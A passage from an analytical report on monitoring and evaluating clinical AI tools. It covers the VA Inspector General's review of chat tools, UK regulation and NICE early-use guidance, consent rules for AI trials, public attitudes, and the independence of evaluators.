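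Ten such hospitals together would normally add 200 allergies a month, and the same rule would raise an alarm at 243. A 25% rise would trigger that alarm in the first month about two times in three. This is a good reason to monitor across a whole public health system. Each hospital would still need its own count, because a fault at one site could go unnoticed in the total.

The rule also assumes that doctors keep correcting errors as carefully as before. If they come to trust the tool and check less, the drop in corrections looks like an improvement even though more errors reach patients. Hospitals can guard against this by having someone compare a random sample of drafts with the patients' records every month.

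### Chat tools at the VHA

*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published in June by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the VHA had hardly any of this in place for two chat tools that its staff were using with patient information. The OIG is a watchdog inside the department that is legally independent of its managers. The tools are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Neither was designed for clinical work. A clinician pastes in patient information, types an instruction (a prompt), and can copy the answer into the patient's record.

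The VA could not measure how much clinicians used the tools for care. The best indicator the inspectors found was activity on discussion sites. One site, for VA GPT, had 10,997 active users in 90 days, but those users did not necessarily use the tool for patient care. The inspectors counted 135 prompts in a prompt-sharing app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care.

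The VA also had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, but the VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could. A clinician who asked Copilot Chat about a new drug before and after that change was in effect using two different tools, and the patient's record would not show which one the clinician had used, or whether they had used AI at all.

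To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cite a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes drafted by AI. It found a rate of hallucinations, or made-up statements, of 1.5 per cent, and 44 per cent of these were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The software also left out 3.5 per cent of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 per cent of those omissions were serious. Error rates depend heavily on the prompt. VA staff wrote their own prompts, which the department did not test centrally, so its error rate could be higher or lower than the study's.

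VHA staff file about 180,000 reports a year in a system for medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The system had no category for AI. The VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a local safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without mentioning the AI tool.

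Nobody had clear responsibility for connecting these steps. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning memo issued in January before the full review was finished, says that the VHA's AI work was driven by an informal collaboration between the department's chief AI officer and the National AI Institute, which had three staff. The two had not coordinated with the patient safety center when they introduced the chat tools.

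The VHA was more careful with Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it is piloting that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Under White House budget office rules, a use of AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health or safety. The VA classified the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts the inspectors found asked for work much like the scribe's.

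VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors reject the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. The VA had reason to supply the tools quickly, since the budget office also tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and clinicians who can't get an approved chat tool may use a public one that the VA cannot monitor. But it could still have kept a log of clinical use, which need not slow anyone down.

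The underlying mistake seems to have been assigning safeguards by product. Officials can assess a scribe in advance because it has one purpose, but staff can use a chat tool for whatever they think of, so a health system has to look at what they are doing with it before it can judge the risk. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat, to go through interview transcripts and documents, but they used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the originals. The VA had given its clinicians tips on writing prompts, but not a tested set of prompts like this one.

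### The recommendations and the VA's reply

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs the VHA:

- Review current use of the chat tools, and define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should be adapted for chat tools in clinical use.
- Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report incidents that involve AI.

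The Under Secretary agreed "in principle" to the review of current use and fully to the other two. The target date for all three is April 2027. The VHA promised guidance on testing before deployment, continued monitoring, training, "transparency mechanisms" and penalties for inappropriate use. By the time of the June report, the patient safety center had already joined the committee that assesses AI and had supplied safety material for future launches of AI tools. It also planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system.

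The recommendations don't explicitly include a log of clinical use or a label on notes written with AI, though the promised transparency mechanisms may provide both. If they don't, the new category will capture only incidents in which someone happened to know that AI was involved. The penalties could also backfire, because clinicians who have used a chat tool in a forbidden way will have good reason to leave it out of an incident report.

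### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are most useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to measure. An evaluator who counts missing allergies will not notice that a tool sometimes mixes up two patients with the same surname, but a nurse might. One report can be enough to show what went wrong. If a drafted note lists a penicillin allergy that appears in neither the recording of the appointment nor the patient's earlier records, the software almost certainly made it up. With labelled notes, investigators could then search for other cases.

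A log also helps here. After the infant died in the first Penda study, investigators could at least establish what the software had recommended. The VHA could not reliably have done the same with its chat tools.

Reports do not give the rate of harm, however. The number of reports to expect is roughly

*R* = *N* × *h* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of times staff used the tool, *h* is the share of uses that led to harm, and *r* is the share of those harms that somebody both traced to the tool and reported. The VA knew only that *R* was zero. Suppose its clinicians had written 500,000 notes with the chat tools in a year, that one note in 5,000 harmed a patient, and that staff recognised and reported 1 per cent of these cases. A hundred patients would have come to harm, the VA could have expected one report, and there would have been a 37 per cent chance of no reports at all. It would also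 have received no reports if the tools had harmed nobody.

The number of reports is a poor way to compare hospitals, because staff at some hospitals report a larger share of harms than staff at others. Suppose one hospital has 12 reports from 60,000 uses of an AI tool and another has 3 from 5,000. The first has the lower reporting rate, at 0.2 per 1,000 uses against 0.6. But if its staff report a tenth of all harms and the second hospital's staff report half, the true rates of harm are 2.0 and 1.2 per 1,000, so the first hospital is more dangerous. Managers who judge hospitals by their reports will tend to punish those whose staff report a larger share of harms.

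Even when the true rate is known, evaluators need a comparison group to tell whether the tool is the cause. An AI tool that makes serious errors in 12 of every 1,000 notes it drafts may be preventing harm if doctors working alone make them in 20, or causing harm if they make them in five. The two sets of notes also have to come from similar appointments.

Finding a comparison group is difficult once every clinic has the tool. The health system could give each major update to a randomly chosen half of the clinics a few weeks before the rest. If it also kept a log of use, it could count how often the tool was used and fairly compare clinics with and without the update. This would test only the update, not the tool as a whole, but updates are among the most likely causes of a sudden new fault.

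### What Britain has and what it plans

In Britain, manufacturers of medical devices must already monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on what further regulation AI needs. Alastair Denniston, who had worked on the second Penda trial, chaired it. The Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its proposals on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises them.

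The Commission wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation, which means limited approval under close supervision, widened as evidence from real use accumulates. It also wants stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives, rather than a single approval. The public could look up a device's safety record, including any incidents, and patients would learn more about when AI is part of their care.

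On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). But on staged authorisation, the government has committed only to "exploring" new routes.

| Measure | Status after the government's response |
|---|---|
| AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox | Running, with a third phase open to applications |
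| Guidance on how companies may change AI devices after approval | Draft promised by December 2026 |
| Rules on which AI products count as medical devices, and in which risk class | Consultation to begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | Being explored |
| Continuous monitoring, public safety information, stronger powers | Accepted, with a timetable due by spring 2027 |

AI Airlock is therefore the only part of this that already operates, but it is a sandbox and does not monitor the tools that hospitals across the country are already using. HTN, a health technology news site, earlier reported that AI Airlock was due to run until spring 2025, so it has run past its original schedule. The Commission's recommendations have shaped the themes for its third phase.

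The consultation on what counts as a medical device may be important because device monitoring covers only tools that meet the definition. Software sold to read scans plainly does, but a general-purpose chat tool that a doctor happens to use for clinical notes may not. Even excellent device monitoring would then miss it, just as the VA's safeguards for high-impact AI missed its chat tools.

Staged authorisation suits rare harms quite well. If a first stage with 3,000 patients produced no injuries attributable to the tool, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the risk of about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the MHRA then opened the tool to a million patients, the evidence would still allow for up to about 1,000 injuries. If it allowed 30,000 patients first, the same limit would imply at most about 30 injuries, and a stage with none would lower the limit to about 1 in 10,000.

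Supervision can hide a tool's faults. If a senior doctor checks the output line by line and corrects the mistakes, few patients will be injured, but that is little evidence of how safe the tool will be when a tired junior doctor only glances at the same output. Hospitals in the supervised stage should therefore record every time a supervisor had to step in. The MHRA should also state in advance how many interventions would stop a product from moving to the next stage, since a tool will be harder to withdraw once hospitals depend on it.

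Like any count of incidents, the public safety information would tend to make the most widely used device look the most dangerous unless it also included how often hospitals used each device.

Hospitals must also be able to do this monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, calls the NHS's capacity, skills and systems "the real test". The evaluation of AI for chest scans found many trusts poorly equipped to monitor their tools.

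### Limited use while evidence is gathered

NICE already has a procedure that resembles staged authorisation. In an early-use assessment, it can recommend a promising product for a fixed period while further evidence is collected and then reassess it for routine use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026) sets out the scope of one such assessment, which covers seven products that mark suspicious areas on prostate scans. Regulators must approve a product for sale before NICE can recommend it in this way, so NICE decides only whether the NHS should use it.

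NICE published its draft guidance on 23 October 2026, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, the draft would let the NHS use and pay for five of seven AI tools during two years of evidence collection. NICE wants more research on the other two before the NHS adopts them. NICE's scope had listed "No information" under both intended use and intended users for one of these, hProstate. The guidance was still a draft in early December. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) gives the impression that the two years are already over, but the evidence from them does not yet exist.

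The companies will have to show how accurate their products are in ordinary use, and how they affect the number of biopsies, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' workload, and patients' outcomes. This list is sensible because, as LungIMPACT showed, measuring reporting times alone would not be enough. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, warned in comments to the Science Media Centre against confusing good performance on scans with better results for patients.

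These products are in some ways easier to monitor than a chat tool. They do one job, and they cannot learn from patients while in use, so each version stays the same until the company replaces it. A radiologist also makes the final decision about every scan. Hospitals will still need to record exact versions, not just brand names. The product that the draft calls DeepHealth Prostate, for example, appears in the March scope as Prostate Suite, formerly Quantib Prostate, with one component still awaiting regulatory approval.

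A fair comparison will be harder to arrange. NHS hospitals were already using three of the five products in March, and some of these hospitals may have no recent figures from before the software arrived. NICE also expects hospitals to use the products for different purposes, so one might use the software to check a radiologist's reading and another to decide which scans to read first. Evaluators who pooled their results would learn little about either use.

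Missed cancers are the most serious problem. NICE plans to judge accuracy by the results of further investigations, such as biopsies. Radiologists score each scan from 1 to 5, and hospitals should offer a biopsy to patients whose scans score 3 or more. Patients whose scans score 1 or 2 can choose whether to have one, and many will decline.

Suppose 300 men have a cancer that needs treatment. With the software's help, radiologists give 270 of them a score of 3 or more and wrongly reassure the other 30. If all 270 have a biopsy but only three of the 30 do, and the biopsies find every cancer, the hospital will know of 273 cancers. It will calculate that the radiologists caught 99 per cent of the cancers, when they actually caught 90 per cent. Some of the 27 unknown cancers will be found only when they cause symptoms, possibly after the two years have ended. Evaluators could correct for much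 of this by offering biopsies to a random sample of men with low scores, but biopsies are unpleasant, carry risks and would be hard to justify for many men who probably don't have cancer. The alternative is to keep linking these men's scans to cancer records long after NICE has made its decision.

Checks on the evidence collection may also be infrequent. In its plan for a different technology, NICE said it would contact the companies within six months to confirm that they had agreements to generate the evidence, then once a year to check that the work was going as planned. That schedule is reasonable for deciding whether to keep paying for a product, but it is much too slow to catch an update that makes the software overlook tumours, so the hospitals that use these products would have to watch for that themselves.

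## Consent when care itself is the experiment

An NHS hospital trust can switch on an approved AI tool for all its patients without asking any of them. If it gives the tool to a random half and compares the results, it is doing research, so it needs an ethics committee's approval and usually some form of consent. Richard Smithells, a British paediatrician, complained in 1975 that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients, but not to give it to all of them. If the tool turns out to be harmful, patients in the trial are better off as a group than they would be if everyone got it, because half of them avoid it and researchers are counting the injuries.

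The rule exists because a doctor is supposed to choose the treatment that seems best for her patient, whereas a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, partly for the sake of future patients. Ethicists usually accept this only under equipoise, when experts are uncertain or divided about which option is better. Equipoise ensures that no patient is knowingly given worse care, and consent lets patients decide whether to take part.

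This reasoning applies better to a doctor choosing a drug than to a trust buying software. Managers may buy a tool to save money or clear a backlog, and a patient who gets it through a general rollout has no assurance that anyone thought it best for her.

### A duty to help the system learn

In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues (2013) reject the sharp line between research and care. Most of the seven obligations they set out fall on health systems and clinicians, who should, for example, respect patients' rights, avoid unnecessary risks and burdens, reduce unfair inequalities and learn continuously from care. The last falls on patients, who should contribute to the common purpose of improving care.

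The argument for that last duty is fairness. Today's patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier ones. If many people take the benefit but refuse to contribute, the system learns more slowly, and those who do contribute carry the whole burden. The duty might cover the use of a patient's records, or a comparison of two common treatments that differ in no way the patient cares about, but not a trial of a risky new drug. In a 2014 article, Faden, Kass and Tom Beauchamp concluded that some low-risk randomised trials could go ahead with simplified consent or none, if the health system was open about its research and had protections in place.

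One objection is that patients came because they were ill and never agreed to this exchange. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people cannot give someone a benefit he did not ask for and then demand payment. Even when someone has a duty, others may not have the right to enforce it. Most people would praise someone for donating blood, for example, but a hospital may not take blood from a patient who refuses.

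Patients may also be unable to avoid the research. In a town with one general practice, they often cannot go elsewhere, as customers can if they dislike a shop's experiments. If a company later sells the improved product, the patients' participation has benefited its shareholders as well as other patients.

These objections have merit, but most of them apply equally to a rollout without a trial. That patient still can't avoid the tool, the company still profits, and nobody learns whether the tool hurt her. The objections are good reasons to give patients a practical way to refuse the tool, whether or not anyone is studying it, but weaker reasons to restrict a trial more than a rollout.

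### Four ways to ask

Suppose 60 general practices join a six-month trial of an AI tool that reads patients' requests for care and suggests how soon each patient should be seen. Thirty practices, chosen at random, use the tool, while staff at the other 30 sort requests as before. The evaluators expect 200,000 patients and count those who are told to wait and then end up in hospital as an emergency.

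With individual consent, each patient reads an information sheet, can ask questions and signs a form. This gives patients the most control, but they have to go through the process while seeking help, and the sickest are the least likely to complete it. Suppose a tenth of patients are frail, and an AI tool raises the rate of emergencies from 1 to 3 per cent among them but leaves it at 0.5 per cent among everyone else. If 10 per cent of frail patients and 40 per cent of the others consent, the trial will miss most of the harm.

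| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.55% | 0.75% | 0.20 points |
| Patients who consent | 0.51% | 0.57% | 0.05 points |

The trial would also need more than ten times as many patients to detect the smaller difference, and it would have lost almost two-thirds of them. The practices with the tool would still have to sort requests by hand for everyone who refused.

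With short verbal consent, a receptionist explains the trial in a few sentences, asks for a yes or no, and records the answer. At 30 seconds a patient, this would take each practice about an hour a week, which is manageable. Patients in the VA's diuretic trial were asked for consent by phone, in a calmer setting because they were not ill at the time. A patient with chest pain should not have to listen to even 30 seconds about research, and may say yes just to get through to a doctor.

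Under notice with opt-out, the practice texts its patients before the trial starts and repeats the message when they make a request, with a button that sends the request to a person instead of the tool. Patients who do nothing are in the trial. Suppose 10 per cent of frail patients and 2 per cent of the others choose the person. If the evaluators can still count those patients' outcomes, an intention-to-treat analysis will find a difference of 0.18 points, or nine-tenths of the real harm. Patients therefore need to be able to refuse the tool without also refusing the use of their data.

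Under a **waiver of consent**, an ethics body lets the trial go ahead without asking participants. This provides the most complete data but gives patients the least control. A waiver is easiest to justify at the practices without the tool, where care does not change and the evaluators need only coded records. It is much harder to justify for patients whose place in the queue depends on new software.

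For this trial, the best choice seems to be notice with opt-out at the practices with the tool, and a waiver of consent for coded outcome data at all 60 practices. But this arrangement respects patients only if they see the notice and a person answers when they press the button.

### What the law allows

The main American rules on research consent, known as the Common Rule, bind the VHA and most other federally funded research. An ethics board can waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

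- It involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, researchers tell participants about the study afterwards.

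The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has allowed similar waivers since January 2024. A minimal-risk trial of AI software that counts as a device can therefore qualify. American rules have no separate category for notice with opt-out, so a board would normally have to approve such an arrangement as a waiver of consent.

Britain has stricter rules for medicines than for software. Since 28 April 2026, researchers have been able to use simpler consent in some medicine trials. To qualify under Health Research Authority (HRA) guidance, a trial must use every medicine as its licence specifies and as part of routine care, and must not add other medicines, procedures or tests. A British version of the VA's diuretic trial could probably have qualified. In one of the guidance's examples, patients watch a short video before an operation, ask questions and sign on a tablet.

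Patients must still agree in advance. The regulations do not allow researchers to waive or presume consent, and the HRA says this rules out opt-out recruitment. In the guidance's hypothetical trial, which assigns each of 80 general practices to one of two diabetes medicines, researchers must also seek patients' consent.

None of this applies to a trial of AI software. The HRA's *Guidance on changes to non-CTIMP clinical trials and other research* says the new regulations do not cover trials of medical devices and other treatments that aren't medicines. The HRA has changed its procedures for those trials to match, but as a matter of policy, not law. An ethics committee therefore has more freedom to decide what kind of consent an AI trial needs, within the law on confidentiality and on adults who cannot decide for themselves. EDITH, the breast screening trial, includes women unless they opt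 out, which British researchers could not do in a trial of two blood pressure pills that doctors have prescribed for decades.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. It exempts research on AI systems that are not yet on the market, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 governs such testing outside a regulatory sandbox. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, though in some countries the developer can assume approval after 30 days without a reply. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

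Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires that each person learn, before taking part, the test's purpose, its length and any likely inconvenience, and how to refuse, withdraw or ask for the AI system's output to be reversed. The developer must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. A safety evaluator could therefore lose the records of patients who left because something went wrong.

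Article 60 originally covered only systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. These include software for triaging emergency patients. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing* describes a plan to add products covered by existing EU safety laws, a group that then included medical devices. The amended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). Makers of medical devices must in any case follow EU device law, which has its own consent rules for clinical studies.

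Article 60 applies only before a system goes on sale. Once a hospital has bought emergency triage software, the Act will require the hospital to tell patients about it but not to ask for their consent. Smithells's complaint applies here too, because a developer needs consent to test the system on a few hundred people, while a hospital can later use it on everyone without consent.

The table shows how the triage trial's options would fare, leaving aside special rules for emergencies.

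| | US, minimal risk | UK, AI tool | UK, medicine | EU, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short verbal consent | Yes, if the board accepts it without a signature | Yes, with ethics approval | In low-risk trials, with a record | Only with a dated record and a copy |
| Notice with opt-out | Only as a waiver | Possible, with ethics approval | No | No |
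| Waiver | Possible | Possible in limited cases | No | No |

### SUPPORT and the risk of ordinary care

Whether the triage trial poses minimal risk depends on what one compares it with. The tool might tell someone having a heart attack to wait, but a receptionist might make the same mistake. American researchers, regulators and ethicists argued bitterly about this kind of comparison after SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for extremely premature infants.

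Too much oxygen can blind extremely premature infants by damaging their eyes, while too little can cause brain damage or death. Doctors commonly aimed for a blood oxygen saturation between 85 and 95 per cent. Between 2005 and 2009, the SUPPORT trial randomly assigned 1,316 infants to the lower part of that range (85 to 89 per cent) or the upper part (91 to 95 per cent). Among survivors, 8.6 per cent of the lower group had severe eye disease, compared with 17.9 per cent of the upper group. But 19.9 per cent of the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 per cent of the upper group.

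In March 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule, found that the consent forms had not adequately described the foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the trial, publicly defended it, as did a large group of bioethicists. Another large group backed the regulator. In June the office suspended its action against the trial's lead university and promised new guidance.

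The trial's defenders argued that both groups received accepted care, so joining added no foreseeable risk. This may be right on average. If ordinary care would have put half the infants in each part of the range, their expected death rate would have been about 18 per cent in or out of the trial.

The critics had the better argument about disclosure. The trial replaced a doctor's choice of oxygen target with a random one, which could change a particular infant's risk even if the average risk stayed the same. The researchers were also measuring death and eye disease because they thought the oxygen level might affect both. A parent deciding whether to enrol a child would surely want to know that. This doesn't mean the researchers were wrong to run the trial, since it found a difference in deaths that had gone unnoticed in ordinary care.

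Families of some of the infants sued for compensation. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they had not shown that taking part caused the injuries. The court did not decide whether the consent forms were adequate.

The notice for the triage trial should therefore say that, although both ways of sorting requests are standard, either might make some seriously ill people wait too long, and that the trial is meant to find out which does so more often.

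### When an evaluation counts as research

In Britain, the consent rules for research apply only if the project counts as research. Under the HRA's online decision tool, any one of three features suggests that a study is research rather than service evaluation: it randomises participants, it changes care from accepted standards, or its findings will apply elsewhere.

The distinction protects patients from researchers who would change their care, but it also rewards weak evaluation. If all 60 practices adopt the triage tool and then check their own admissions, they can probably call it service evaluation and avoid review by a research ethics committee. If they draw lots to decide which practices adopt it first, they need full review, even though fewer patients are exposed to the tool in the first months. The Leeds heart valve study shows how much the label can matter. A project classed as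 service evaluation may have no independent body to stop it and no public record of its planned outcomes.

Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and infections fell sharply. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections objected that the project was research without proper ethics review or consent, and data collection stopped. In early 2008, after public protest, the office let it resume. Doctors had been free to use the checklist all along, so the dispute was only about measuring its effects without that review or consent.

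AI makes the distinction between research and care harder to apply because a hospital may test, adjust and use a tool at the same time. In September, the HRA (2026) asked for greater clarity about when work on AI counts as research, and promised clearer guidance under a two-year plan. A better test would be how much a project changes patients' care and risks. Randomising the start dates of a rollout that will happen anyway changes little, so a quick, independent review would be enough. A hospital that gives everyone an unproven autonomous tool needs much closer review, even if it has no plans to publish.

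### Do people object to experiments?

A health system may also avoid randomising because it expects public anger. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), by Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues, reports 16 studies of such objections, with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce catheter infections. Some participants read that he would print safety steps on doctors' badges, and others that he would put them on a poster. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one or the other for a year, then adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone. Healthcare workers had similar objections.

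Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation in *Critical Condition* (2020), a study of experiments by companies. They found that people dislike an experiment about as much as they dislike its worst part. Suppose 15 per cent of people object to badges and a different 15 per cent to posters. Then 30 per cent will object to part of a trial that uses both, so the trial will be less popular than either policy even if nobody objects to experimentation itself.

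Heck, Meyer and colleagues answered this in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the trial. Many rated the trial below the policy they liked less, which the simpler explanation cannot account for. But Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis tried other scenarios and concluded that "experiment aversion does not appear to generalize", the title of their 2023 paper. Other researchers replied that the new data did not show the effect was absent.

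Aversion to experiments therefore seems to depend on the scenario and perhaps the wording. Participants in these studies also judged a stranger's decision in a short story, so the results don't show whether they would refuse to join a trial themselves. A hospital may get complaints about a trial but none about an untested rollout, because the rollout doesn't remind anyone that there was a choice. Evaluators could reduce this risk by explaining what would happen without the trial.

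### What patients want to be told

In March and April 2026, Ipsos ran workshops for the Health Foundation in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where 78 members of the public heard from experts and discussed how regulators should treat AI in healthcare. They put accuracy first and generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They also wanted human oversight, stricter rules for riskier uses, and monitoring after deployment, and put safety ahead of speed. The MHRA adds that participants did not want AI to make care worse for any group.

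The workshops were about regulation, not whether people would accept random assignment, and 78 people are too few to estimate how common a view is among the public. But they do show that participants, after time to think, wanted evidence that a tool is as good as a clinician in ordinary care and harms no group. A health system can't show either without some kind of fair comparison, which would often have to be the sort of experiment Meyer's subjects disliked.

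Polls give better estimates, but the answers depend on the options offered. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults. For a tool that decides a patient's place in the queue, 58 per cent thought patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out, 17 per cent thought they should be told but not be able to opt out, and 18 per cent thought no notice was necessary. The NHS does not have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver care, and for most such tools, a website notice can meet its duty to inform patients.

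Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a poll of 4,039 adults about AI note-taking software, or scribes, in which 81 per cent wanted clinicians to tell them and ask for consent before using it. The King's survey covered the same kind of software, but the strongest option it offered was an opt-out, which 59 per cent chose. In both polls, most people wanted to know and to be able to refuse. Neither shows how many would insist on being asked if they had an easy opt-out.

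A notice is not much use if patients don't see it. One patient told Healthwatch that her surgery's website mentioned an opt-out but nobody brought it up at the appointment, and that she would have said less if she had known. In the poll, 48 per cent were comfortable with a scribe at a routine check, but only 23 per cent when discussing domestic abuse. Some patients might leave out something important instead of asking the doctor to switch the software off. Evaluators would not find this harm by checking the notes against a recording.

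A patient survey by CHAI, an American coalition that works on standards for health AI, found that telling people about AI can reduce trust if nobody explains who oversees it and how patients are protected. In the Healthwatch poll, 69 per cent said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly promised to check the software's work. A trial notice should therefore mention AI and name the people who check its output and can stop the trial.

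Britain's National Commission on AI regulation recommended a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed. This covers telling patients but not obtaining their consent, and an ethics committee would still have to decide what a trial like the one of the triage tool requires.

### Clinicians are participants too

A trial of an AI tool also studies the people who use it. The Ottawa Statement, guidelines on cluster trials that Charles Weijer, Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues published in 2012, counts health workers as research participants if a study intervenes on them or collects identifiable information about them. Under the statement, a manager can permit a clinic to take part but cannot consent for the people in it.

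The second trial at Penda Health in Kenya required written consent from both clinicians and patients. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3 per cent) declined. The trial excluded a larger group, another 570 patients, because the clinicians who saw them had not consented.

Such a low refusal rate shows that asking every patient for consent can work when research assistants are there to ask. In ADAPTABLE, the American aspirin trial, only about one in thirty of the people approached enrolled. But Penda's patients were waiting to see a clinician when the assistants approached them, and some may have thought it unwise to refuse. Refusing probably didn't keep the software out of their care, because Penda switched it on by clinician rather than by patient. Patients learned that the study involved AI, but not whether their own clinician had it.

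Agweyu and colleagues also excluded people who could not consent because of impaired mental capacity and those who needed emergency treatment. This protected them from research they could not agree to, but left the trial with no evidence on some of the patients for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. The infant with low blood oxygen who died during the first Penda study might well have been excluded from the second. To gather evidence on such patients, a testbed needs an approved way to include them, such as consent from a relative or, in emergencies, consent afterwards where the law allows it.

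Clinicians who volunteer may be unusually keen on the software or confident in their own work, so their results may not apply to their colleagues. An employer can avoid this by making the tool part of the job and randomising who gets it first, but then staff cannot refuse to use it. They should still be able to refuse interviews and extra surveys.

Taking part can also put clinicians' jobs at risk. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers checked some of the clinicians' responses to red alerts and judged most of those unjustified. A manager who knew which clinician gave each response could use such ratings to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Clinicians who fear this may follow bad advice to keep their scores up, which would make patients less safe and make the tool look more influential. Evaluators can promise to keep individual results from managers, with a stated exception for a clinician who is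 putting patients in danger.

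## When evaluators depend on one institution

Evaluators, like clinicians, can come under pressure, and one who needs a health system's money or records may soften bad news. Evaluators can depend on one institution for funding, access to data and sites, permission to publish, the survival of the body that supports them, and the patients and record system they study. Depending on an institution for money or permission tends to bias what evaluators tell the public, and losing access or a sponsor can end a study. Even an honest result can be wrong for other populations if it comes from only one.

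### Money and the NHS's £10 billion programme

*UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 the NHS set out how it would spend £10 billion on technology over three years. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* puts the total benefits at £41 billion over a decade. AI accounts for only part of the £10 billion, which also covers a single patient record, cyber security and an online hospital. But NHS England gives most prominence to AI note-taking software for clinicians and an AI triage tool in the NHS App.

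The triage tool has had an initial trial at one general practice in Sussex, which has 23,000 patients. NHS England plans to offer it to more than 200,000 people within a year and to every user of the app by April 2028. It reports that the tool cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29 per cent. Shorter queues help patients, but this figure doesn't show whether anyone with a serious illness was told to wait. The Oxford and RAND Europe study of AI triage will not finish until January 2027, and it will not compare patients' outcomes with and without AI.

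A BMJ editorial, *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, contrasts the programme with how Britain handles medicines. A regulator approves a new drug, NICE assesses its value, and doctors expect evidence from randomised trials before the NHS adopts it widely. NHS England buys and hosts the AI tools and also sponsors some of the evidence. James Murray, the health secretary, said at the launch that he was certain the innovations he had chosen would get patients to the right care faster. An evaluator who found otherwise would contradict both Murray and NHS England, which controls access to the patients.

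The best-known evidence for the note-taking software comes from a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital at nine London sites, which found that clinicians could spend nearly a quarter more of their time with patients. The hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits for patients and clinicians* (2025) describes the work as sponsored by NHS England. Sponsorship doesn't make the finding false, and the hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* says the independent Health Foundation commented on the initial design and advised during the study. Two months before the results came out, Mary Dixon-Woods, a professor at Cambridge, warned in THIS Institute's *Response to the publication of Fit for the Future* that nobody yet knew how such software affected patient safety. A study of clinicians' time doesn't answer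 that question.

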